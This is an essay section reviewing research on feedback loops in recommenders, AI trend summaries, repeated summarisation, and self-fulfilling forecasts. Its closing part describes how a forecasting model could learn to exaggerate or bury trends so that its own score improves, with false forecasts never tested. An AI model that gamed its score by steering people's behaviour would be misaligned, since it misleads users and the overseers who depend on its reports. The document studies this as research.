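One simulation compared five recommenders, each showing a single user five items at a time for 5,000 steps. The user's interests degenerated fastest when the recommender knew which items would reinforce themselves most, and second fastest when it knew the user's current interests perfectly. Degeneration was slower with two standard learning methods that sometimes try unfamiliar items, and slowest with random recommendations. With every method except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. The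 recommender that caused the fastest degeneration also collected the most clicks in the long run, so a platform that judged itself by clicks would consider it the best.

Trying items at random does not reliably help, because it can reveal the items that reinforce themselves most. A steady supply of new items can help, since the platform can then limit how often it shows any one item. News gives a trends page that supply, so a story about one bridge closure will eventually fade. But a recurring theme, such as anger at the mayor, can return under a new headline each week. The theory also assumes that interest can grow without limit, which is unrealistic because people get bored.

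### Popular items crowd out the rest

*Popularity bias* is a recommender's tendency to favor items that are already popular. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendations, starting from a million real movie ratings by 6,040 people. In each round, a recommender produced lists of movies, and simulated users accepted some of them, mostly from the top of the lists. The simulation then added estimated ratings for the accepted movies to the data for the next round. Over time, all three recommenders suggested increasingly popular movies and covered less of the catalog.

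As a made-up example, suppose the movies in people's histories average 500 ratings and the recommended ones average 700. If accepted recommendations make up a tenth of the data after one round, the average rises to 520, and the next recommendations start from there. In their version of this argument, Mansoury and colleagues assume that recommended movies are always more popular than those in the existing data. Users in their simulation also found movies only through recommendations. These assumptions make some concentration almost inevitable, so the study explains the mechanism better than it predicts the size of the effect.

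Women had contributed only about a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes changed more than men's. Those recorded tastes moved toward the initial average of all users, which mostly reflected men. Nobody's actual taste changed. Similarly, a summary of what "people" are saying could move toward the largest group's view without anyone changing their mind.

Researchers can also misread such a loop by looking only at its end. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated shopping on Amazon and reported that the loop made each person's purchases more varied, while overall demand concentrated on a few popular items. A few months later, the same team revised the finding about individual variety in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which added data from the music service Last.fm and followed each simulation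 over time. Individual variety fell with every recommender in both datasets.

The earlier result came from comparing simulations in which people followed recommendations to different degrees. Suppose someone who rarely follows them goes from buying in 10 product categories to 8, while someone who often follows them goes from 14 to 11. The second person still buys in more categories, but both buy in fewer than before. Comparing topics with and without an AI summary on a single day could mislead in the same way.

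### When a language model reads what it recommended

In some newer recommenders, a language model receives a user's history as text and writes the recommendations. If the user accepts them, the next history includes the model's own suggestions. This resembles the fast route in a summary loop, where reactions to one summary become input for the next.

In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) tested such systems on records of movies, books and local businesses. They cut off the real data at a certain date and divided the time after it into five periods. In each period, they replaced what people had actually consumed with an equal number of recommended items, then retrained the system.

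For one movie recommender, Park and colleagues checked which item in each user's history received the most *attention*, a measure of how heavily a language model draws on each part of its input. For 86 to 92 percent of users, it was an item the recommender had suggested earlier. They point out that this was a stress test, because every new item in the history was a suggestion. When they kept real choices for half of the new items, the figure fell to between 45 and 65 percent.

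A focus on recent items could explain these numbers, even if the model doesn't favor its own suggestions. With that focus, its suggestions would come first for nearly everyone in the first test and for about half of users in the second, which is close to what happened. This would still matter for trends, because a summarizer also works mostly from recent posts. If most of those posts are reactions to its last summary, it will draw on them even if it doesn't favor them.

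The accuracy results were more encouraging. The movie recommender's *recall*, the share of people's real later choices that it recommended, fell by up to 6 percent over the five periods with only suggested items, but rose by 24 percent with half real choices. This fits Hardt's finding that fresh data weaken the influence of a loop's starting point.

Park and colleagues also found that the recommender's internal representation of users split into two groups, and that the distance between the groups grew from 3.7 to 9.3. Defining the groups by their final positions, as they did, produces some growth by itself, but a conventional recommender showed little or none under the same procedure. The groups hardly differed in favorite genres or in how popular their recommended movies were, so it is unclear what the split means for users.

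Repetition did not correct factual errors either. Another system in the study used a language model to guess facts about users. About 93 percent of its guesses about occupation were wrong, and the error rate was still above 93 percent in the last period. It labeled many users "film critic," a category that did not exist in the data. More rounds do not help if none of the new data show that a guess was wrong, and a false headline can persist through several updates for the same reason.

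### A model that boosts the trends it predicts

The simulation closest to a summary loop is in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The language model GPT-4 received data on what simulated users of a short-video platform were watching and predicted which hashtags would take off. The platform could then boost those hashtags, and the resulting views became part of the data for the next forecast. GPT-4 did not write summaries for users, so the simulation covers the effect of prominence but not of wording.

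Zhang and colleagues compared this policy with no intervention and with fixed rules that reacted to current activity. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when views are spread equally and close to 1 when almost all go to very few recipients. The table shows averages over nine runs per policy.

| Policy | Inequality of views | Average watch time | Hashtag diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
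| No intervention | 0.886 | 9.66 seconds | 4.469 bits |
| Fixed rules | 0.893 | 9.67 seconds | 4.469 bits |
| GPT-4 forecasts | 0.964 | 9.79 seconds | 4.469 bits |

A coefficient of 0.886 would result if about 11 percent of the competitors for views split them all equally and the rest got none. For 0.964, the figure would be less than 4 percent. This concentration came with a gain of about 1 percent in viewing time.

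Hashtag diversity is identical to three decimals under all three policies, and so is its variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the platform's topics did not narrow. But a measure of what people watch would probably have changed at least slightly after such a large shift in views. This one may instead reflect the hashtags that creators put on their videos, whether or not anyone watched them. If so, a platform could have as many topics as before while nearly everyone sees the same few.

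It is also unclear how much of the concentration the language model caused. The fixed rules barely changed anything, so they may have boosted less than the GPT-4 policy did. A simple formula that boosted as strongly as that policy might have had the same effect.

In a second experiment, GPT-4 advised creators on what to post. Inequality of views fell slightly, from 0.953 to 0.942, and inequality in the gifts that creators received from viewers fell from 0.62 to 0.58. A model can therefore be part of the loop without concentrating attention, and its effect depends on whether it controls what people see. Views started out much more unequal in this experiment (0.953) than in the first (0.886). The two experiments had different lengths and settings, and those differences alone changed inequality almost as much as the forecasts did, so little can be inferred about any real platform from the exact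 values.

### Writers who adapt to a ranker that never changes

A summarizer with fixed weights can still change what people write if they learn what it tends to include. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *CHASE* with an unchanging language model that ranked documents over 20 rounds. The documents came from six areas, including shopping, news and debate.

In each round, a statistical model compared the top 10 percent of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and number of citations, and picked the five that best distinguished the top documents. A second language model then rewrote about 29 percent of the other documents to resemble the top ones on those five features, and was told not to change any facts. A third model, from a different company, judged the documents' quality.

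Gao and colleagues found that the correlation between a document's quality and its resemblance to the winners was weak at the start and fell in all six areas, by an average of 0.068. For web questions, it fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Resemblance to the winners therefore became an even poorer sign of quality.

To test whether any repeated rewriting would have this effect, they also ran a version with randomly chosen targets in three areas. The correlation rose slightly for shopping and debate, where it had fallen by 0.047 and 0.065 in the main experiment. For news, it fell by 0.036, compared with 0.104 in the main experiment, so rewriting alone may explain about a third of the decline there.

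Quality changed little in several areas and improved in shopping. The documents did not become noticeably more alike, although "content homogenization" is part of CHASE's full name. Real marketers might do more damage than the simulated writers, who were told to keep the facts intact, but they would not receive such a clear account of what the ranker rewards.

This experiment applies to trend summaries better than most recommender studies do, because it doesn't depend on retraining. Marketers who use X's tools to follow trends could study which posts appear in Grok's stories and imitate them. The summaries might then become a worse guide to what people care about, even if Grok and the average quality of posts stayed the same.

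### How much is simply preference?

In most of these simulations, users choose largely from what the recommender offers, so its influence is strong by design. Several studies of real behavior find that people's own preferences matter more. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook in which individual choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* describes research by Homa Hosseinmardi and Duncan Watts, which found that people who watch extreme content mostly seek it out. The article also cites a study in which only 0.4 percent of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels.

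In 2024, Hosseinmardi, Watts and colleagues tested this on YouTube with automated accounts that copied the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts continued to watch what the real person had watched. Others, called *counterfactual bots*, switched to following YouTube's recommendations. On average, these bots watched less partisan content than the real people did, and the difference was largest for people who had watched a lot of it.

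That is good evidence against the idea that YouTube pulls unwilling viewers toward extremes. It is weaker evidence about feedback over many years, because the bots started with histories that earlier recommendations may have shaped. People who watch extremist channels often look for them, but someone who sees a trending headline about a bridge on the home page may not have been looking for anything. The reader's preferences still affect whether they click or post.

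Experiments that change people's feeds have had mixed results. During the 2020 US election, researchers altered some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months. This changed what those users saw but had no measurable effect on several political attitudes. A later experiment on X compared the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People were more active with the algorithmic feed, and some of their political views changed.

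Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The Facebook experiment therefore partly compared the alternative feed with a version of the normal feed that limited such claims more than usual.

Field evidence that a recommender can lock into a bad state is rarer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an intervention gave a recommender fresh data about its users. The data corrected mistaken estimates of their preferences, and the match between users and content improved in the long run. This suggests that the recommender had been stuck in a stable state when a better one was reachable, as the theory allows, but it does not show how common the problem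 is.

### The people who supply the posts

Even a perfect experiment on individual users would miss how ranking changes what people post. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a November commentary for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Clementson (2026) argues that people who post learn which messages ranking rewards, and that over time this changes the supply for everyone. The political scientist Kevin Munger likewise considers the audience's influence on producers "by far the largest effect" on social media.

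Suppose many users have learned from ranking that angry jokes about the mayor do well. Researchers then give a random half of the readers a chronological feed. Both halves still see posts by the same people, who already write angry jokes, so the researchers would find a small difference between the two feeds even if ranking had made all the posts angrier.

Clementson makes an argument but does not measure the effect, and a change in supply need not be for the worse. In the CHASE simulation, for example, the quality of the documents stayed stable. But the argument explains how the effects on individual readers could be weak while the effect on the platform is large. It also applies to most of the experiments on AI summaries, which changed what readers saw but not the supply of posts. The TripAdvisor study is a partial exception because later reviews were closer to the summaries, but it did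 not show whether reviewers were learning what the summaries favored.

Simulations can run for many rounds and let the supply of posts change, but their designers decide how people react. Field experiments measure real reactions, but they usually last a few months, and the groups being compared share the same supply of posts. To measure the effect on supply, a platform would have to give whole communities different versions of its trends page for long enough that people changed what they post.

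## What happens to a story when its summaries are summarized again?

Even when the number of posts holds steady, a story can become a different one after several rounds of summaries.

In an invented example, an engineer writes about a closed bridge, "Rust in the cables may be one reason, but the inspectors haven't reported yet." The post spreads, and a model summarizes the topic three times.

| Round | Summary | What readers post next |
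|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Bridge closed; engineer says rusted cables may be to blame" | "An engineer says it's the rusted cables" |
| 2 | "Users blame rusted cables for bridge closure" | "Who let the cables rust?" and "The inspectors haven't said anything about rust" |
| 3 | "Anger over rusted bridge cables, though some users question the claim" | |

Each summary is a fairly reasonable description of the posts the model received. But the first one included the rust and left out the inspectors. The qualifiers disappeared next, as "may be one reason" became "may be to blame" and then a direct statement of blame. The attribution changed from an engineer to "users," and the third headline gives no source for the rust. It attributes the doubt to "some users," although the doubt was part of the original post.

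Most experiments on this process feed a model's text back to a model with no readers in between. This isolates the effect of the rewriting.

### Which details survive

In a *transmission chain*, the laboratory version of the telephone game, each participant retells what the previous one passed on. For *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran such chains with ChatGPT, using material from five earlier experiments on people. They ran five chains per experiment. In each chain, the model shortened a story, then its own summary, and then that second summary.

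ChatGPT kept much the same things that people keep. In reports on consumer products, statements about dangers, such as a shoe strap that can cause a sprained ankle, were about 52 percentage points more likely to survive than other statements. The advantage was about 32 points for social information over other facts, 12 for negative events over positive ones, and 6 for details that fit gender stereotypes over details that didn't. One story mentioned a man taking an old woman's bag, without saying whether he was helping or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly resolved such ambiguities negatively.

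Most of the change happened in the first step, so a single summary is enough to introduce these biases. The study is small, and its model dates from January 2023. If current summarizers have the same bias toward threats and gossip, the details they keep will also tend to be the ones people want to post about.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each of 100 chains began with the same 195-word article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. At each of 100 steps, a fresh copy of the model received only the previous message and passed on "the important parts." On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 marked details survived to the end, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, and the 6–3 council vote survived in 30 percent of them. Hedges and quotations usually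 disappeared within the first few steps. When Ghafouri and Ferrara finally asked the model to write for a human reader, it restored almost none of the lost details.

Some of the details were lost simply because the text shrank to about 50 words, which is too short for 26 details. A trend summary is about that short from the start. The order of the losses matters more for the loop, because the first details to go were the ones a reader would need to judge the story. Another text in the study set out three views on data privacy. After 100 steps, an average of 0.9 views remained, and only 59 percent of the texts still mentioned that the choice involves trade-offs. People who read the final versions from such chains rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

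The chains also reduced emotion, especially morally charged negative emotion. This matches Weibo's cheerful summaries better than ChatGPT's bias toward threatening content, so the direction of these biases probably depends on the model and its instructions.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly chains pull a property of different texts, such as toxicity, toward the same stable value, called an *attractor*. They fitted a line that predicts the property's value after 50 steps from its value in the original text. A flat line means that the original value doesn't help predict the final one. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the model had to "take inspiration" from a text or continue it than when it had to rephrase the text without changing the meaning. A platform that asks for a catchy "hook," as X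 does in its data feed, probably allows more drift than one that asks for a plain digest.

In all of these chains, the model receives only the last message. A trend summarizer also receives new posts, any of which can bring back a lost detail.

### Do claims become more certain?

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked at qualifiers. Five language models paraphrased sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrote them for newspaper readers and patients. Another model judged whether each new sentence sounded more or less certain than the original. Most of the five models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

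When the models repeatedly paraphrased their own output, nearly all of the change in the science sentences came in the first rewrite, while changes to the radiology sentences continued to accumulate over later rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. This may be because the radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the science sentences, so more hedges were left to remove after the first rewrite.

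When models rewrote the science sentences in a newspaper style, they changed the certainty of 44 to 75 percent of them, depending on the model. Human writers changed it in 24 percent of their news versions, though they had not worked under the same conditions. Explicitly telling the models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases roughly equal, but the certainty of about 40 percent of the sentences still changed.

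Ghafouri and Ferrara found that texts moved toward a middle level of assertiveness instead. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very timid to absurdly sure ("mathematical fact"). On a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, the versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, each version's average score was close to 4.4.

The two results are compatible, because Belem and colleagues also found that models weakened some confident sentences, though less often than they strengthened tentative ones. Both studies therefore suggest that summaries will make a rumor sound more certain. If people hedge their posts about the bridge because nobody knows the cause yet, the summary will tend to sound surer than they do. The exact percentages deserve some caution, since human raters agreed only weakly about which of two sentences was more certain, though the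 judging model matched their average opinion somewhat better than a typical rater did.

### How "people say X" keeps X available

A summarizer can pass on a claim without vouching for it. In *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), Liu tested this in October 2026 with simulated communities where language models wrote all the articles.

Liu chose twelve facts and paired each with a false version. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in September 2015, and the false version moves it to Houston. For each fact, each of four models (from the GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families) played two writers, who each wrote one short article per round for five rounds. A writer always received twelve texts. Six gave the false version, two the true version, and two were shared background.

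Liu varied the last two pieces. After two shared rounds, the community split into two branches. In one branch, writers received the two articles their own branch had produced in the previous round. In the other, they received outside material with the same word budget. Three-quarters of this outside material gave the false version, the same share as in the continuing supply. The experiment produced 768 articles, including 96 per branch in the final round.

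| Final-round articles that… | Outside material | Returned articles | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 (2.08 to 13.54) |
| contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 (−4.17 to 11.46) |
| endorse it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 (−22.92 to 6.25) |
| explicitly reject it | 15 | 18 | +3.12 (−3.12 to 10.42) |
| adopt the true version | 25 | 22 | −3.12 (−9.38 to 3.12) |

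So the complete false claim became more common while endorsements became rarer. Both can happen when writers with conflicting accounts report the conflict. One article stated, "Most community posts place the event in Houston," and then mentioned Washington. That sentence accurately describes what the writer received without endorsing it, but it also gives the next writer enough to repeat the error. The next writer can report the disagreement again, so the claim can circulate indefinitely without anyone asserting it. For this briefing, articles that mentioned Houston without rejecting it rose from six out of eight to all eight, while endorsements fell from two to none.

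Trends pages normally report what people are saying. X describes its Grok stories as summaries of posts, so nearly every claim in them is attributed to users, at least implicitly. A check only for false assertions would pass "Users blame rusted cables for bridge closure," even if the cables were fine.

Liu's numbers are small, however, and the results varied by model and by claim. The increase in complete false claims comes from seven articles, six of them by Kimi, which went from 17 to 23 out of 24. The other models had little room for an increase, because each had included the false claim in at least 22 of its 24 articles without feedback. The fall in endorsements could be due to chance, as its interval includes zero, and DeepSeek endorsed the false claims more often with returned articles (six times instead of three). Unrejected mentions of one false claim, a quotation attributed to the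 German politician Heiko Maas, fell from six to four.

Some checks support the pattern. A second model that labeled the final articles found changes in the same directions. Endorsements were also lower across the last three rounds combined, at 41 out of 288 instead of 66. A small repeat with four of the facts and two of the models again had slightly more false claims that were not rejected, and fewer endorsements.

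Both branches kept receiving the false version from outside. That is why 85 articles contained it even without feedback, and probably why removing the false detail from returned articles made little difference overall. The experiment therefore measures what a loop adds to a claim that already has other sources, but does not test whether a loop could sustain a false claim by itself.

Attributed claims persisted, whereas quotations and attributions disappeared early in the telephone games, probably because the inputs differed. A model summarizing a single account can drop the source's name without causing confusion, but a summary of two conflicting accounts needs some way to distinguish them. Trend summaries could keep or lose attributions, depending on how much the posts disagree.

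### When generated text crowds out human text

Generated text can also displace the human text that a model would otherwise receive. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated a system that answers factual questions by searching a collection of documents and giving the best matches to a language model. They added the generated answers to the collection and repeated the process for ten rounds in total.

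The researchers first added five generated texts per question. With most search methods, these texts filled more than half of the top five results. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10 percent of the top 50 results, and the top results had become more alike.

The growing number of generated texts explains part of this. If five models each add one text per question in every round, there are 50 after ten rounds, enough to fill the top 50. The first round is better evidence of a preference for generated text, because only a few such texts were competing with a large collection. But each had been written to answer the exact question, so its high rank may have been justified.

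The share of correct answers stayed about the same throughout. By the tenth round, however, the top five results almost always contained the right answer for questions the model answered correctly, and almost never for questions it got wrong. Chen and colleagues also found that very few answers still changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The errors had become harder to correct because documents containing the right answers had dropped out of the top results.

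The study takes its name from a 1974 theory by Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who argued that people keep quiet when they think their opinion is unpopular. In the simulation, human text ranks lower, but nobody keeps quiet. Something similar could happen on X if Grok's replies crowd out posts by people. The simulation provides little evidence of how likely that is, because X probably relies more on engagement to select posts than a search engine does to select results.

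### A small bias applied to many messages

A bias that is hard to notice in one text may matter if a large share of people's messages pass through the same model. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (May 2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues measured such biases and used theory to work out how they might spread.

Researchers asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for instance toward gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted opinions in the same direction.

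The theory places such a model between people in a social network. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). In each round, everyone forms a weighted average of their own original opinion, with weight λ, and what their contacts appear to think, with weight 1 − λ. The model rewrites the contacts' opinions first and pulls them toward a fixed point. Let *m* be the share of the difference between two opinions that survives the rewriting, and let *b* be the average shift from applying the rewriting once to people's original opinions. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the average opinion eventually shifts by

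*b* × (1 − λ) / (1 − *m*(1 − λ)).

This has the same form as the stable point of the summary loop, with *m*(1 − λ) as the feedback gain. If λ is 0.1 and *m* is 0.9, the gain is 0.81 and the final shift is about 4.7 times *b*. If people are more stubborn, with λ at 0.5, the final shift is slightly smaller than *b*.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60 percent of whom used a model whose bias matched the measured edits. The average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That figure is a prediction about simulated people who accept every edit, not a measured change in real opinions, and such a ratio can be large simply because the one-off bias is small.

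Tsirtsis and colleagues separately tested X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to a post. They ran X's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok supported the post in 35 percent of its statements about pro-choice posts and in most of its statements about pro-life posts. Without the instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives," the remaining bias was not statistically significant. The test covers only one topic, and X may give Grok different instructions for trend summaries. But if one instruction can bias explanations this much, the bias that enters a summary loop is partly the platform's editorial choice.

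### Do shared beliefs lock in?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that if people learn from a model that learns from them, the population will eventually settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

The proof relies on double counting. Suppose 100 people repeatedly measure some quantity, with random errors, and report their beliefs to a model that combines and broadcasts them. Each person treats the broadcast as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier report. They become more confident and report that confidence to the model, which also counts it as new evidence.

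Let *u* be the weight the model gives to each person's report and *v* the weight each person gives to the broadcast. The recycled confidence grows without limit if 100 × *u* × *v* is above 1, so weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. Recycled confidence then grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence at a steady rate, so the errors in the first few measurements end up outweighing everything people learn later. Below the threshold, everyone converges to the truth.

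The proof assumes that people keep trusting the broadcast and never notice that it repeats their own views. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, and that fact-checking works against lock-in. They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model consulted an "authority" that summarized the copies' own views. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one end of the scale. But the copies were told how much to trust the authority, so the simulation illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

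The real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, mainly in morality, politics and religion. Diversity in those areas fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all subjects, it fell for both. The basic prediction that diversity would fall therefore has mixed support.

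They also checked what happened when the website switched to a new version of a model, which had presumably learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three switches. Other measures were less clear for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo switch. In a further analysis that followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed downward, but only two declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not.

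These results are suggestive, but a new version can change people's requests for reasons unrelated to feedback, such as being better at certain tasks. Falling diversity is also a much weaker finding than lock-in, since messages can become more alike because people are converging on something true or have all found the same use for a chatbot.

### The slow route through training

Summaries can also affect later models through their training data. Research by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, first released in 2023, described *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose the rare parts of the original data. Perez and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that models sometimes collapse toward the most likely outputs. A trend summary might first lose an unusual observation, such as the detour that floods when it rains.

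Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that developers can avoid model collapse by keeping the original human data and adding generated data to it. This agrees with Hardt's result on fresh data.

Developers often let people choose which outputs go into the next training set. Most earlier theory assumed that these people's preferences stay the same, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) allows them to change. In each round, simulated users pick their favorites from a model's output, the model trains on those favorites, and the users' preferences drift toward what the model now produces.

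One experiment used an image generator that initially produced ten kinds of pictures in roughly equal shares. After 20 rounds of training, airplanes made up more than 95 percent of the output if users had initially preferred them, and cats dominated if users had initially preferred cats. When real pictures made up 90 percent of the training data in every round, the mix stayed nearly even with either initial preference.

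Wei and colleagues also proved that with enough real data, the model and the preferences settle into a single stable state regardless of where they start. But the proof relies on a very conservative limit. With preferences as strong as those in the experiment, it applies only if less than one part in ten billion of the training data is generated, so it does not cover the encouraging result at 10 percent. In another run, which began with a preference for airplanes, half of the training data was real and evenly mixed. Frogs, horses, ships and trucks each made up 6 to 8 percent of the final output, compared with 10 percent of the real data.

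## Could a summarizer learn to create the trends it reports?

So far, the summary loop has been an accident. The summary of the bridge closure attracted 600 extra posts, but the model's training would have been the same if the summary had attracted none. If a developer instead trains or selects models by how accurately they forecast trends, or by how many people click, a model can get a better score by changing what people do.

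### When exaggeration is the best forecast

Suppose a model reports the probability *p* that a topic will trend by evening, and the platform publishes the report. People look up topics they expect to be big, so the actual probability is 0.2 + 0.7*p*. The developer scores the model by squared error, which is the square of the difference between *p* and the outcome (1 if the topic trends, 0 if it doesn't).

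The only report that matches the actual probability is two-thirds, because 0.2 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 2/3. But as in the earlier coin example, a wrong report can have a lower expected error.

| Report | Actual probability | Squared gap between the two | Remaining uncertainty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 37.5% | 46.3% | 0.008 | 0.249 | 0.256 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
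| 100% | 90% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The expected error is the sum of the two columns before it. The squared gap is what most people would call inaccuracy. The remaining uncertainty is the error that remains even when the forecaster knows the actual probability, and it is largest for a coin toss. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the gap. In this example, a report of 100 percent slightly increases the gap but removes more than half of the uncertainty, because the topic becomes nearly certain to trend. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this split to explain why forecasters exaggerate, and shows that a score based on the gap alone would reward honest forecasts.

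A report of 0 also scores better than the honest one, because it helps keep the topic obscure. A model that improves its expected score in small steps ends up reporting 0 if it starts below 37.5 percent and 100 if it starts above. It doesn't stop at the honest report on the way up. Weaker influence leads to milder exaggeration. If the actual probability were 0.467 + 0.3*p*, the honest report would still be two-thirds, but the best-scoring one would be about 79 percent, and the topic would trend 70 percent of the time.

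Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters who cannot influence the outcome do best by reporting what they believe. Another is the logarithmic score, which is closely related to what language models optimize in training. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that changing the rule does not generally solve the problem. For every strictly proper rule, there are cases where exactly one report is honest and a different report scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, an honest report almost never scores best unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

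For yes-or-no questions, a special scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close to honesty as one likes, but it has to penalize errors near some probabilities enormously more than errors near others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee such closeness. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly chosen effects, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the actual probabilities was 0.10, which is about the distance produced by putting one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low. Real influence is not random, so this average is a poor guide to how much a trend forecast would exaggerate.

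An honest forecast can be harmful too. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would prove accurate if published. The squared error is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the 10 percent forecast, which would probably spare the bank. Tests of past forecasts would not reveal the influence either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of validity.

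A model can also improve its score by keeping a topic off the page. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm that also applies to trends. Suppose the bridge closure would trend with a probability of 50 percent if the platform displayed it, and a celebrity wedding with a probability of 25 percent. The platform displays the topic with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast. If the model forecasts both honestly, the platform displays the bridge closure and the expected error is 0.25. If the model reports 20 percent for the bridge closure, the platform displays the wedding instead, so the expected error falls to 0.19 and the false forecast is never tested.

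Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, produced this behavior in small models. The models forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker, and their training accounted for how the forecasts affected the choice. They became very accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. A platform that checked only the topics it displayed would probably consider such a model its best.

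### Does training teach a model to exaggerate?

Hudson built the incentive into the training, whereas ordinary retraining on past outcomes treats each outcome as given, whether or not the report helped cause it. In the trend example, ordinary retraining settles at the honest report of two-thirds. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to honest reports.

*Reinforcement learning* instead tries different outputs and makes the ones that score well more likely. In the example, reports near 100 percent score best, so training can lead the model to them even if it doesn't represent its influence on readers. The same scoring rule can therefore produce an honest forecaster or an exaggerating one, depending on how the developer uses it.

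AI safety researchers have debated this problem since at least 2019, when the short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" appeared online. In the story, a company builds a machine to make accurate predictions, and people begin to worry about self-fulfilling predictions. For example, a prediction that stocks will rise may cause them to rise.

According to a forum comment that begins *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?*, the incentive arises when people act on a prediction before the developer uses the result for training, and it disappears if nobody sees the prediction until the outcome is known. Hiding the prediction does remove the incentive, since an unseen forecast can't influence readers, but a trends page is meant to be seen. The claim about when the incentive arises is too strong. In the example above, people act on the reports, yet ordinary retraining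 still settles at two-thirds instead of 100 percent.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a post about the same machine, describes how this could happen without rewarding influence. A predictor with only a rough model of itself might learn that its predictions usually come true. Similarly, a trend model could learn from old records that topics it has labeled as big tend to grow, and raise its forecasts for them.

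Self-confirming predictions can also end up far from anything that would have happened otherwise. In *Predicting perverse donors*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a donor who has written a check for £1 million but first asks the recipient to predict the amount. The donor then gives £1 less than the prediction, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more, up to a limit of £2 million, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. The donor's original plan to give £1 million makes no difference in either case. In the summary loop, this corresponds to a feedback gain of 1, so even a tiny push eventually moves the result to the limit.

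Armstrong admits that such donors are implausible. He is more worried about forecasts that lead people to try something new or give up. For instance, if a respected AI predicts that a company will make no profit next year, the owner may close it and so confirm the prediction. A commenter objected that a simple predictor could not learn to exploit this, because its training data would contain no examples. Armstrong answered that ordinary forecasts already change behavior a little, so a model could gradually learn which ones are most self-fulfilling. That could happen, but only if something in the process favored influential forecasts over equally honest ones.

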